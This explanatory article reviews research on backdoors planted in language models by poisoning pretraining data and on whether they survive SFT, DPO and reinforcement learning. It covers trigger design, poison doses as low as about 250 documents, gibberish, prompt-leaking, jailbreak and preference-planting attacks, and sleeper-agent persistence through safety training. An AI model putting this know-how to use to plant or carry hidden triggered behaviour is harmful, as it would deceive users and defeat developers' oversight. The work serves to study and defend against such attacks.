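# Backdoors implanted during pretraining and whether they survive post-training

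## What is a pretraining backdoor, and what does it mean for one to survive?

A pretraining backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an outsider plants in a language model by getting text into the data used in the first stage of training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular piece of text, and then it does what the outsider intended. The backdoor survives if the model still shows this behaviour after the developer has finished the later stages of training. Whether the model learns the behaviour and whether the behaviour survives are separate questions, and an experiment can settle one without settling the other.

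### How developers train a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus, most of it scraped from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure treats planted documents the same as honest ones. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes as "knowledge without behavior". A base model can continue almost any text but does not dependably answer questions.

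Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses. These examples are formatted with a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and the model learns to respond in that format.

The next stage is preference training. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the standard pipeline. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a second model.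 The developer supplies pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as the reference point.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. A program checks whether the model's answer is right. With the algorithm GRPO, the model makes a batch of attempts at the same task, the program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. Not every developer uses every stage. According to *What Broke & Why*, reasoning and agent projects often skip preference training.

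The Olmo 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI documented from end to end, show how little compute post-training can take next to pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Then came 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which is more next-token prediction on text selected for code, maths and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that the 32-billion-parameter base used about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including one early round of SFT. The remaining post-training took about 7,100 GPU-hours for the chat version and 97,000 for the reasoning version. Post-training still directly affects how the model answers people, which is also where a backdoor does its harm.

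### Poison, trigger and backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular piece of text, called the trigger, is present.

Suppose a prankster publishes web pages in which the words "marmalade lighthouse" always come just before rhyming couplets, and a crawler adds those pages to a corpus. A model trained on that corpus might learn to write in rhyme whenever those words appear, whatever the subject. It would normally give a lasagne recipe in ordinary prose, but would write the recipe in couplets if the user also mentioned a marmalade lighthouse. "Marmalade lighthouse" is the trigger and the rhyming is the planted behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could try thousands of prompts and see nothing odd.

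Published experiments commonly use a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears. Some poisoning needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. For example, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tried to make models favour one product over another for every user who asked for a comparison.

### Installation and survival

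A backdoor is installed if it works at the end of pretraining, or at the end of whichever stage contained the poison. In the example, the base model continues a passage about marmalade lighthouses in verse. The backdoor survives if the planted behaviour is still measurable, relative to an unpoisoned model, after clean post-training. "Clean" means only that the developer's post-training data contain no poison. The developer does not know about the trigger, so does not train against it.

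The comparison with an unpoisoned model is necessary because any assistant will sometimes write verse. Zhang and colleagues say an attack persists if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO relative to models without the poison. This is a fairly low standard. A backdoor that fires on one triggered prompt in a hundred meets it if the clean model never does the same thing, so saying that a backdoor survived means little without saying how often it fires.

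Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the post-training recipe, and one that survives a short run of reinforcement learning may not survive a longer one. The agent experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 training tasks in the RLVR stage. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues report that about 18.7 billion tokens passed through the RLVR trainer.

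Whether a backdoor survives post-training determines who is exposed to it. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory uses a base model directly, and most people use an assistant produced by post-training. If post-training removes the planted behaviour, the backdoor doesn't affect those users, however well it worked in the base model. It can still affect people who build on an openly released base model, because they start from a model that still contains it. The Allen Institute, for example, published the Olmo 3 base models and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished assistants.

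A backdoor sometimes fires more often after post-training than before it. In one configuration that Hu and colleagues tested, a 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor fired on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining and 13.1% after SFT. A prompt counted as a hit if any of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. SFT did not add the backdoor, since its data were clean. The test prompts used a chat format that the base model had not yet learned, so the planted association could not show up in the results until SFT taught the format.

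Other backdoors cannot be tested before post-training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a base model will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers makes no visible difference until the model has learned to refuse. For these backdoors, a low score at the end of pretraining is weak evidence that installation failed.

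### How researchers measure a backdoor

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A model that showed the behaviour on every prompt would also have a high ASR, so Souly and colleagues report two other measures. Clean accuracy is the share of responses that stay normal when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay normal when the prompt contains a similar but different string. An attacker wants all three to be high, so that the model shows the behaviour only when the exact trigger is present.

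Gibberish needs a measure of its own, and researchers use perplexity, which is roughly how unlikely a text is under a language model. For a text of N tokens to which the judging model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

which is the inverse of the typical token's probability. If the judge gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Random characters score far higher. Zhang and colleagues call a response gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100 under a separate chat model, meaning that the average token had a probability below 1%, and they report the share of responses over that line. Souly and colleagues instead report the average rise in perplexity per token when they append the trigger, and treat a rise above 50 as noticeable degradation. A result from one of these papers is a percentage and a result from the other is a difference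 in perplexity, and there is no simple way to convert between them.

A backdoor's measured success also depends on how many tries the attacker gets, because a language model samples its answers and the same prompt can produce the planted behaviour once and a normal answer the next time. Hu and colleagues draw 32 responses to every prompt. Pass@1 is the share of individual responses that show the behaviour, while Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses does. They argue that Pass@32 suits a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger across many turns and users, while the attacker needs only one success.

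The two figures can differ greatly. A backdoor that fires on 2% of single responses would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time, if the attempts were independent and each had the same 2% chance (1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 0.48).

Measured figures do not follow this formula, because the backdoor fires more often on some prompts than on others. The same 4-billion-parameter configuration had a Pass@1 of 2.2% after SFT, averaged over three training runs. Independent tries at that rate would give a Pass@32 of about 51%, but the measured value was 13.1%. The successes were concentrated in that 13.1% of prompts, which averaged about five successes in 32 tries. Repeating a prompt on which the backdoor almost never fires gains the attacker little. The chance of at least one success over 32 different prompts is considerably higher than 13.1%, because each new prompt may be a susceptible one.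 Comparing ASRs across papers requires checking how many attempts each figure is based on and whether those attempts repeat the same prompt.

### What the attacker does not control

An attacker could also poison a later stage, such as the example answers for SFT or the human rankings for preference training. These attacks can be more potent, but they require access to data that developers often commission, check and keep private. Pretraining data is easier to reach because it comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, but an attacker who poisons it knows almost nothing about the rest of the training process.

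Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know the model's architecture, tokenizer or chat template and could not influence its post-training. They wrote their poison as conversations in the formats of five existing chat models and left out the format of the model they were attacking. That model also marked its turns with special tokens that plain text could not reproduce, so the planted behaviour had to carry over to a format that was not in the poison.

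The attacker also doesn't choose when in training the poison appears. Experimenters scatter the poisoned documents at random through the corpus, so clean text surrounds and follows nearly all of them. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, the model trains on another 150 to 200 billion tokens of separately selected text after the main corpus and before SFT. Hu and colleagues had no such phase in their pretraining, and they call its effect on poison an open question. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, lists resistance to post-training among the problems a real attacker would still have to solve.

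The attacker does control the amount of poison, which can be stated as a rate or a count. The poisoning rate is the share of all training tokens that are poisoned, and the poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents. At a rate of 0.1%, the main one used by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker needs 100 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion, the same rate requires 5.9 billion tokens, or some 3.5 million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. If the count is fixed instead, the rate falls as the corpus grows. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model of 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one of 13 billion. The larger model had far more clean data because both were Chinchilla-optimal, meaning they were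 trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Document counts have a weakness too, because documents vary in length. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, but these contained about the same amount of text, roughly 500,000 tokens.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the worry that backdoors can outlast safety training dates from January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show backdoor behaviours, such as inserting security flaws into code, and found that the backdoors persisted through standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer and the user does not see.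 Of the remedies Hubinger's group tried, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on well-behaved examples worked best, especially on smaller models.

Later work suggests that backdoors inserted after pretraining survive only partially. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that benign SFT cut a plain backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than half, and that the reinforcement learning that followed left most of the rest intact.

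*Sleeper Agents* tested whether backdoors survive safety training, using models in which the experimenters had made sure the backdoors were installed. Zhang and colleagues object that all of the poisoning took place after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Someone who posts text on the web cannot concentrate the malicious data in this way, and the model may go through much more than safety training after seeing it. The study therefore left untested whether poisoning a small share of a pretraining corpus could install a backdoor, and whether that backdoor would survive as well as one installed by fine-tuning. It could plausibly survive less well because the poison is so dilute, or better because the model learns it along with everything else it knows. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues investigated this by training models from scratch on poisoned corpora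 and then aligning them with clean data.

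## Which backdoors survived when a model was poisoned from scratch and then aligned?

Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours in models that they trained from scratch, and three still had a measurable effect after clean SFT and DPO: a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, a backdoor that makes it repeat its prompt, and a planted preference that works without any trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, did not show up in the aligned models, most likely because pretraining never properly installed it.

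### The training runs

The group used the code for OLMo, the Allen Institute's first family of open models, to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the corpus used to train the original OLMo. In the main experiments, 100 million of those tokens, or 0.1%, were poison. Each attack had its own models, so the attacks could not interfere with one another. Three weaker doses of the gibberish attack brought the total to seven poisoning settings, or 35 poisoned models across the five sizes. Clean models of each size served as a comparison.

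All the poison was written as conversations because the eventual targets were chatbots. These conversations imitated the chat formats of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon.

The group ran SFT on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, to teach helpfulness, and on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a set of human preference judgements from Anthropic, to teach safety. Not all of those preferred responses are safe, so the group first used Llama-Guard-2, Meta's safety classifier, to remove the unsafe ones. It then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

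Zhang and colleagues scored every attack after SFT and again after DPO. For the base models, they published only sample outputs, because attacks on conversations are hard to score on models that cannot yet hold a conversation. When an attack fails after post-training, it is therefore unclear from the scores whether post-training removed the behaviour or pretraining never installed it.

### Gibberish on demand

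Each poisoned document for the denial-of-service backdoor contains a user message with the trigger and an assistant reply of random characters, which are different in every document. To test the backdoor, the group appended the trigger to ordinary instructions from the public dataset Unnatural Instructions and measured the share of responses with a perplexity above 100.

After both SFT and DPO, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The paper shows the results for each model size in a bar chart with few exact values, but its heading for this result is that poisoned models respond with gibberish "(almost) always". Without the trigger, poisoned models produced gibberish as rarely as clean ones, and they did about as well on general benchmarks.

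The group proposes a fairly benign use for this backdoor. A publisher could place the trigger on its own web pages so that an assistant that retrieves those pages cannot produce anything useful from them. An attacker could also disable an assistant by putting the trigger in any document the assistant is likely to retrieve.

The backdoor survived both SFT and the DPO that followed. Hu and colleagues later found that the success rates of their agent backdoors also barely changed during DPO.

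### Repeating the prompt

Companies often place private instructions before a user's message, and a user can steal them by getting the model to repeat its whole input. Zhang and colleagues call this context extraction. In their poisoned conversations, a user asks an ordinary question followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeats the question word for word.

They scored each response by the longest sequence of tokens it shares with the prompt, in the same order but with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the prompt. A score of 100% means the whole prompt leaked. They drew ten responses to each prompt and counted only the highest score.

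The paper compares poisoned models given the trigger with clean models given a handwritten request. This is a demanding comparison, because clean models can also leak their prompts if someone asks cleverly enough, and the paper's first author had earlier published handwritten requests that do this. The handwritten request did better at 604 million parameters. In the larger models the trigger extracted more, and its advantage grew as the attacker sampled more responses.

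The 604-million-parameter result does not necessarily mean that the backdoor failed to survive, because a trigger can have a large effect on a model and still do slightly worse than a good handwritten attack. One could test survival at that size by comparing the poisoned model's leakage with and without the trigger, or by giving the trigger to a clean model.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) supply part of that comparison in *Train Once, Answer All*. To save money, they put the data for ten unrelated experiments into a single pretraining run, in which they retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. One experiment replicated two of the backdoors, with poison that they generated using the original group's code. The poison for the context extraction backdoor made up 0.1% of the tokens and the poison for the denial-of-service backdoor 0.01%. Each backdoor had its own trigger.

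The trigger sharply raised prompt leakage for one backdoor and gibberish for the other, but only in the model trained on the poison. Without a trigger, that model behaved much like the clean one. The clean model was an unusually good control because it started from the same random parameters and trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the experimental data. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained smaller and larger versions, and context extraction still worked at 179 million parameters, less than a third of the smallest size Zhang and colleagues tried.

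Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the models straight after pretraining, with no safety tuning. Their replication is therefore good evidence that the two backdoors install reliably, in a newer architecture and alongside nine other experiments, but it doesn't show whether they survive alignment. It does weaken one explanation for the result in the 604-million-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues suggested in their October 2024 preprint that larger models may be more prone to pick up malicious patterns during pretraining. Since a 179-million-parameter model can learn this backdoor, size probably did not limit installation. The published version of the paper moves towards a different explanation, that larger models are better at following instructions and so may be more exposed to this attack.

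Even the base models copied prompts less accurately than the paper describes. Zhang and colleagues write that the 7-billion-parameter model reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly, but the sample they print is missing a passage from the middle.

### A preference that needs no trigger

Zhang and colleagues call planting preferences in a model "belief manipulation". They wrote 50 comparisons between competing products, picking the favoured product at random. They also wrote 50 factual comparisons in which the favoured answer was always wrong, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. For each comparison, GPT-4o generated 50 questions with two opposite answers. The researchers put 40 of the questions, with the favoured answers, into the poison and kept the other ten for testing.

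For each held-out question, the group compared the probabilities the model gave to the favoured answer and to the same answer with the names swapped, without having the model generate any text. The attack counted as successful if the favoured version was more probable.

On this measure, poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers about both products and facts, after SFT and after DPO. The chart of increases over the clean models only goes up to 25 percentage points, so the poison changed the outcome of at most about a quarter of the comparisons. A model can shift on this measure without changing its recommendation, since a full answer could mention both products and hedge.

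The dose was large in its repetition. Forty questions for each of 100 comparisons makes 4,000 distinct conversations, each only a few sentences long, so the corpus would have to repeat each one hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated this attack and did measure both stages. They trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and reused three of the product comparisons. They poisoned each model to favour one side of a single comparison. They then applied clean SFT on chat and safety examples, without DPO, and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice.

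The table shows results at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, measured as the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Increase before SFT | Increase after SFT | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

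Poisoning instilled the preference about equally well at every model size, but SFT removed more of it from the larger models. In the two largest, one to three points remained. Each of the three comparisons used 20 held-out questions, so a gap that small is hard to tell from noise.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% for a single comparison is also far higher than the rate Zhang and colleagues used. If their 100 comparisons shared the budget equally, each had 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. Graf and colleagues also tested 0.001%, and at 1.3 billion parameters the increase was 11.2 points before SFT and 2.3 points after it.

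The two studies disagree about larger models. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after alignment in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it did not clearly depend on size. Graf's group found an effect that had nearly disappeared by 709 million parameters. The studies used different corpora, different amounts of pretraining per parameter and different SFT data, and neither varied its SFT data, so we can't tell which difference matters. The later study is the better guide to how much SFT removes because it measured the effect before and after. However, it tested only three product pairs, and its largest model is small.

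Graf's group also tested whether the poison had to look like a chat transcript to work, since a data filter could easily spot that format. They rewrote it once as questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", and once with no labels. Before SFT, both versions shifted the models about as much as the transcripts did. After SFT, the unlabelled version had an effect of 9.0 points in the smallest model and essentially none in the two largest. The question-and-answer version still had an effect of 2 to 3 points in those two.

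### The jailbreak backdoor

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Zhang and colleagues tried to create a universal one, a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request it was added to. They built the poisoned conversations by adding the trigger to harmful requests from HH-RLHF and following each with an unsafe answer. To test the backdoor, they appended the trigger to the requests in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and used Llama-Guard-2 to label each response safe or unsafe.

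The poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than the clean ones after either SFT or DPO. The group has published two incompatible explanations for this.

In their October 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor", and contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors survived safety training. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they wrote that SFT and DPO were not why the backdoor failed, because models trained with 0.1% poison could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training.

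Under the first explanation, pretraining installed the backdoor and alignment removed it, but under the second, pretraining never installed it, so the experiment did not test survival. The abstract is the same in both versions and reports that three of four attacks persisted, so a reader who stops there could easily conclude that safety training removed the fourth. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that alignment removes pretraining backdoors is relying on an explanation that has since been dropped from the paper.

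The second account fits the results better. When the trigger was present, the aligned models often broke down into rambling text with hints of unsafe content, while clean models gave safe replies. If alignment had erased what the models learned from the poison, the trigger should have made no difference. The base models offer weak evidence for the same account. The paper prints one sample from the 7-billion-parameter base model, which starts to respond to a harmful request and then drifts into nonsense, and it gives no unsafe rate for any base model.

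The trigger did have a lasting effect on these models, though not the one the attackers wanted. Counting only unsafe answers misses it because broken text is mostly harmless. If the group had scored the same outputs for gibberish, they might have recorded a weak denial-of-service backdoor. They suspect the intended behaviour didn't take hold because a coherent jailbreak needs more than 0.1% poison or a more capable model.

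### How little poison was enough

Because pretraining is expensive, the group looked for a minimum dose using only the most effective attack, denial of service. They trained new models of all five sizes with poison making up 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens, in addition to the original 0.1%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the lower rates correspond to 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens.

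At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the results after alignment were similar to those at 0.1% for every model size. At 0.001% the backdoor was still clearly effective after SFT and DPO, but Zhang and colleagues claim no clear effect at 0.0001%. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, and the tenfold steps between poisoning rates are too coarse to place it more precisely. At 200 to 300 tokens per poisoned conversation, 1 million tokens would be roughly 3,000 to 5,000 conversations.

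The threshold applies to installation and survival together, because the group scored the models only after post-training. At 0.0001%, the backdoor may have failed to install, or it may have installed weakly and then faded. The replication by Bordt and Pawelczyk doesn't show which happened, because it used 0.01%, well above the threshold.

There is no reason to expect the same minimum for other attacks, because random characters are about the easiest response a model could learn. The jailbreak failed at a poisoning rate 100 times higher than was enough for gibberish. Nobody in this group tested context extraction or belief manipulation below 0.1%.

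### How far the results reach

The models were weaker than their sizes suggest. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo run, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. The 604-million-parameter model scored 47%, only four points lower, though it had less than an eleventh of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss small enough for their models to stand in for fully trained ones. That seems reasonable for gibberish, which requires no skill, but it is harder to accept for the jailbreak. It is also harder to accept for claims about size, because the larger models were barely more capable than the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that incomplete training may be why they saw no pattern with size except in context extraction.

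The study also did not measure how much results vary from run to run. The group planned to release 105 checkpoints, one for each combination of setting, model size and training stage. Run-to-run variation would not explain a large effect such as 100% gibberish, but it could explain small differences between neighbouring model sizes.

The alignment was also simple by current standards. It used two public datasets and, unlike later work by Hu and colleagues, no reinforcement learning.

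Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check at the end which still work. This would let them test backdoors at full scale without paying for extra runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that this is feasible at a small scale by running ten experiments in a single training run. The experiments altered 1.8% of the training data, and accuracy on held-out benchmark questions fell from 55.5% to 55.2%.

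The most important limit is that every model trained on the same amount of data. The smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, whereas a developer would normally give a larger model more data. A poisoning rate of 0.001% therefore always meant 1 million tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether the backdoor depends on the rate or on the amount. If it depends on the amount, 1 million tokens might still be enough in the full OLMo run, where they would be only about 0.00005% of the data. Separating the two requires changing the size of the corpus while holding the amount of poison constant, as Souly and colleagues did a year later.

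## How many poisoned documents does it take to install a backdoor?

Until late 2025, researchers who studied pretraining poisoning generally assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set their doses as percentages, mainly 0.1%. If the assumption is right, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply proportionally more poison. In a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, 0.1% is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion.

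In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich reported that installing a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. About 250 documents installed a backdoor that produces gibberish in models of every size they trained. They had reason to expect this, because larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution from the extra clean text. The group measured its main backdoors only up to the end of pretraining and studied whether backdoors survive post-training in small side experiments.

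### The pretraining runs

The group trained models from scratch at four sizes, 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. It placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus, for 12 configurations. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with the same three numbers of poisoned documents, for another 12. It trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

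Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The group chose gibberish because a base model can produce it before any post-training, so the group could test the models at regular intervals during pretraining. In each test, the model continued 300 passages of clean text with and without the trigger, and the group compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

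The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the size of each corpus and gives the number of poisoned documents that would make up 0.1% of the corpus.

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | 250 documents as a share | Documents for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
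| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. In the successful cases, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, above the group's threshold of 50.

In Anthropic's published charts, the rise at the end of training with 250 documents was about 240 in the smallest model and somewhere between 400 and 520 in the other three. The smallest model also learned the backdoor latest, about three-quarters of the way through training, even though its corpus had the largest share of poison. Under the fixed-share assumption, it should have learned the backdoor first. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes disappeared, and the rise was between about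 355 and 460 in all four models.

The trigger made almost no difference for a long stretch of training, and then its effect rose steeply. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the rise began after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full dose was 250 or 500. In the 600-million-parameter model, it began between 150 and 250. Runs with 100 documents probably failed because they ended just before the backdoor would have appeared. Of the three doses tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, but the exact minimum wasn't measured, and 150 might have been enough for the larger models.

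Across the four model sizes, the corpus grows with the model, so those runs alone can't show that the amount of clean data makes no difference. A larger model might need fewer poisoned documents, offsetting the heavier dilution. Runs with half and double the usual corpus separate the effects of model size and corpus size. At 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora. This is the clearest pretraining evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the corpus, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with more than twentyfold across the four sizes.

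The experiments also can't show whether documents or tokens are the right unit, because all the poisoned documents followed one recipe. A comparison with Zhang and colleagues' results hints that it may be tokens. Their minimum dose lay between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, and 100,000 tokens is about 330 to 500 of their short conversations. Souly and colleagues got no backdoor from 168,000 tokens and a reliable one from 420,000. The two results are consistent when measured in tokens but seem to conflict when measured in documents. The comparison is loose, though, because the threshold from Zhang's group covers installation and survival together.

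### Switching from English to German

Gibberish could be a special case, because producing random tokens takes no skill. The group therefore tried a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. The output stays fluent, and anyone can check for the switch. In the poisoned samples, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger.

To save money, the group resumed pretraining from an existing checkpoint instead of training new models from scratch. It used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models that the research organization EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training, and started after 71,000 of the model's 143,000 batches. A batch is the set of texts that a model processes before each parameter update, and here it held 1,024 sequences. The group varied the share of poisoned sequences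 in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches appeared (every batch, every second or every fifth). It then measured the ASR as the share of triggered continuations that switched to German, counting each sampled continuation once.

At any given density of poisoned samples within a batch, the ASR depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far, and the number of clean batches in between made little difference. When each batch held more poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total to reach the same ASR. The group hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and fifty poisoned samples contribute to only one update if they share a batch, rather than fifty if they are spread over fifty batches. The group leaves testing this for further work and doubts that the effect matters in practice, because a real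 attacker's documents would rarely share a batch.

The paper describes these runs inconsistently. It gives their length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another, and the overall poisoning rate as 0.1% to 5%, although poisoning 10% of every fifth batch already works out to 2%. The pattern holds across all settings, but the exact rates are uncertain.

The group also tested whether a model is harder to poison after training on more clean text. It took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate (which scales each parameter update). All three reached a high ASR after about four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. With Pythia's original learning rates, the checkpoints needed about the same number of poisoned batches, though the earliest gave noisier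 results.

The poison did little other damage. The group compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score moved by more than one percentage point.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

The widest test of dilution comes from fine-tuning, where a training run takes little enough compute to repeat many times. The attacker in this test poisons SFT data, so the results help show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, but they are little evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

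The group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The data combined harmless instructions, harmful requests without the trigger followed by refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliant answers (the poisoned samples). The group always used as many refusals as poisoned samples and varied the number of harmless instructions to make datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

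The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complied with, depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Increasing the dataset size a hundredfold barely changed it. The model kept refusing harmful requests that had no trigger or contained a similar string instead.

The group repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned samples than Llama did. The group could not explain why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models. When the group instead taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

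Other features of the training run mattered more than dilution. In the German experiment on 1,000 samples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% ASR from 90 to 20. The order of the data mattered too. When the group placed all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more poisoned samples after 10,000 harmless ones than after 1,000, so clean data can make a backdoor harder to install, at least when all of it comes first. The group has no good explanation for this and did not see the same effect in the Pythia checkpoints.

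### The fitted equations

To summarise these trends, the group used symbolic regression, in which an algorithm searches through formulas made of simple operations such as multiplication and exponentiation. It required a mean error below 0.01 and chose the simplest formula that qualified. For Llama, with n samples in the dataset and β poisoned ones, the result is

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

0.86^β shrinks quickly as β grows, so the size of the dataset soon has little effect. With 30 poisoned samples, 0.86^30 is about 0.011. The formula then gives 0.86 × 1,000^(−0.011), or about 80%, for a dataset of 1,000 samples and about 76% for one of 100,000. To get back to 80% in the larger dataset, an attacker would need 34 poisoned samples instead of 30. If the result depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, the attacker would need 3,000.

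The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar shape:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

In both formulas, the number of poisoned samples needed for a given ASR grows roughly as log log n. This growth is very slow but not zero, which is one reason the group writes "near-constant" and not "constant".

The formula for Pythia leaves out the dataset altogether:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β).

The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples here as well, but this is almost certainly a slip. The formula gives about 14% for β = 1, 48% for β = 2 and 90% for β = 4, so if β counted samples, four poisoned texts would be enough to backdoor a model of 6.9 billion parameters. The percentages do match the checkpoint experiment, in which the ASR was high after four fully poisoned batches. If β counts those batches, β = 4 means about 4,100 poisoned sequences. The absence of n from the formula also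 shows less than it seems to, because in that experiment the clean data came before the poison and did not dilute it.

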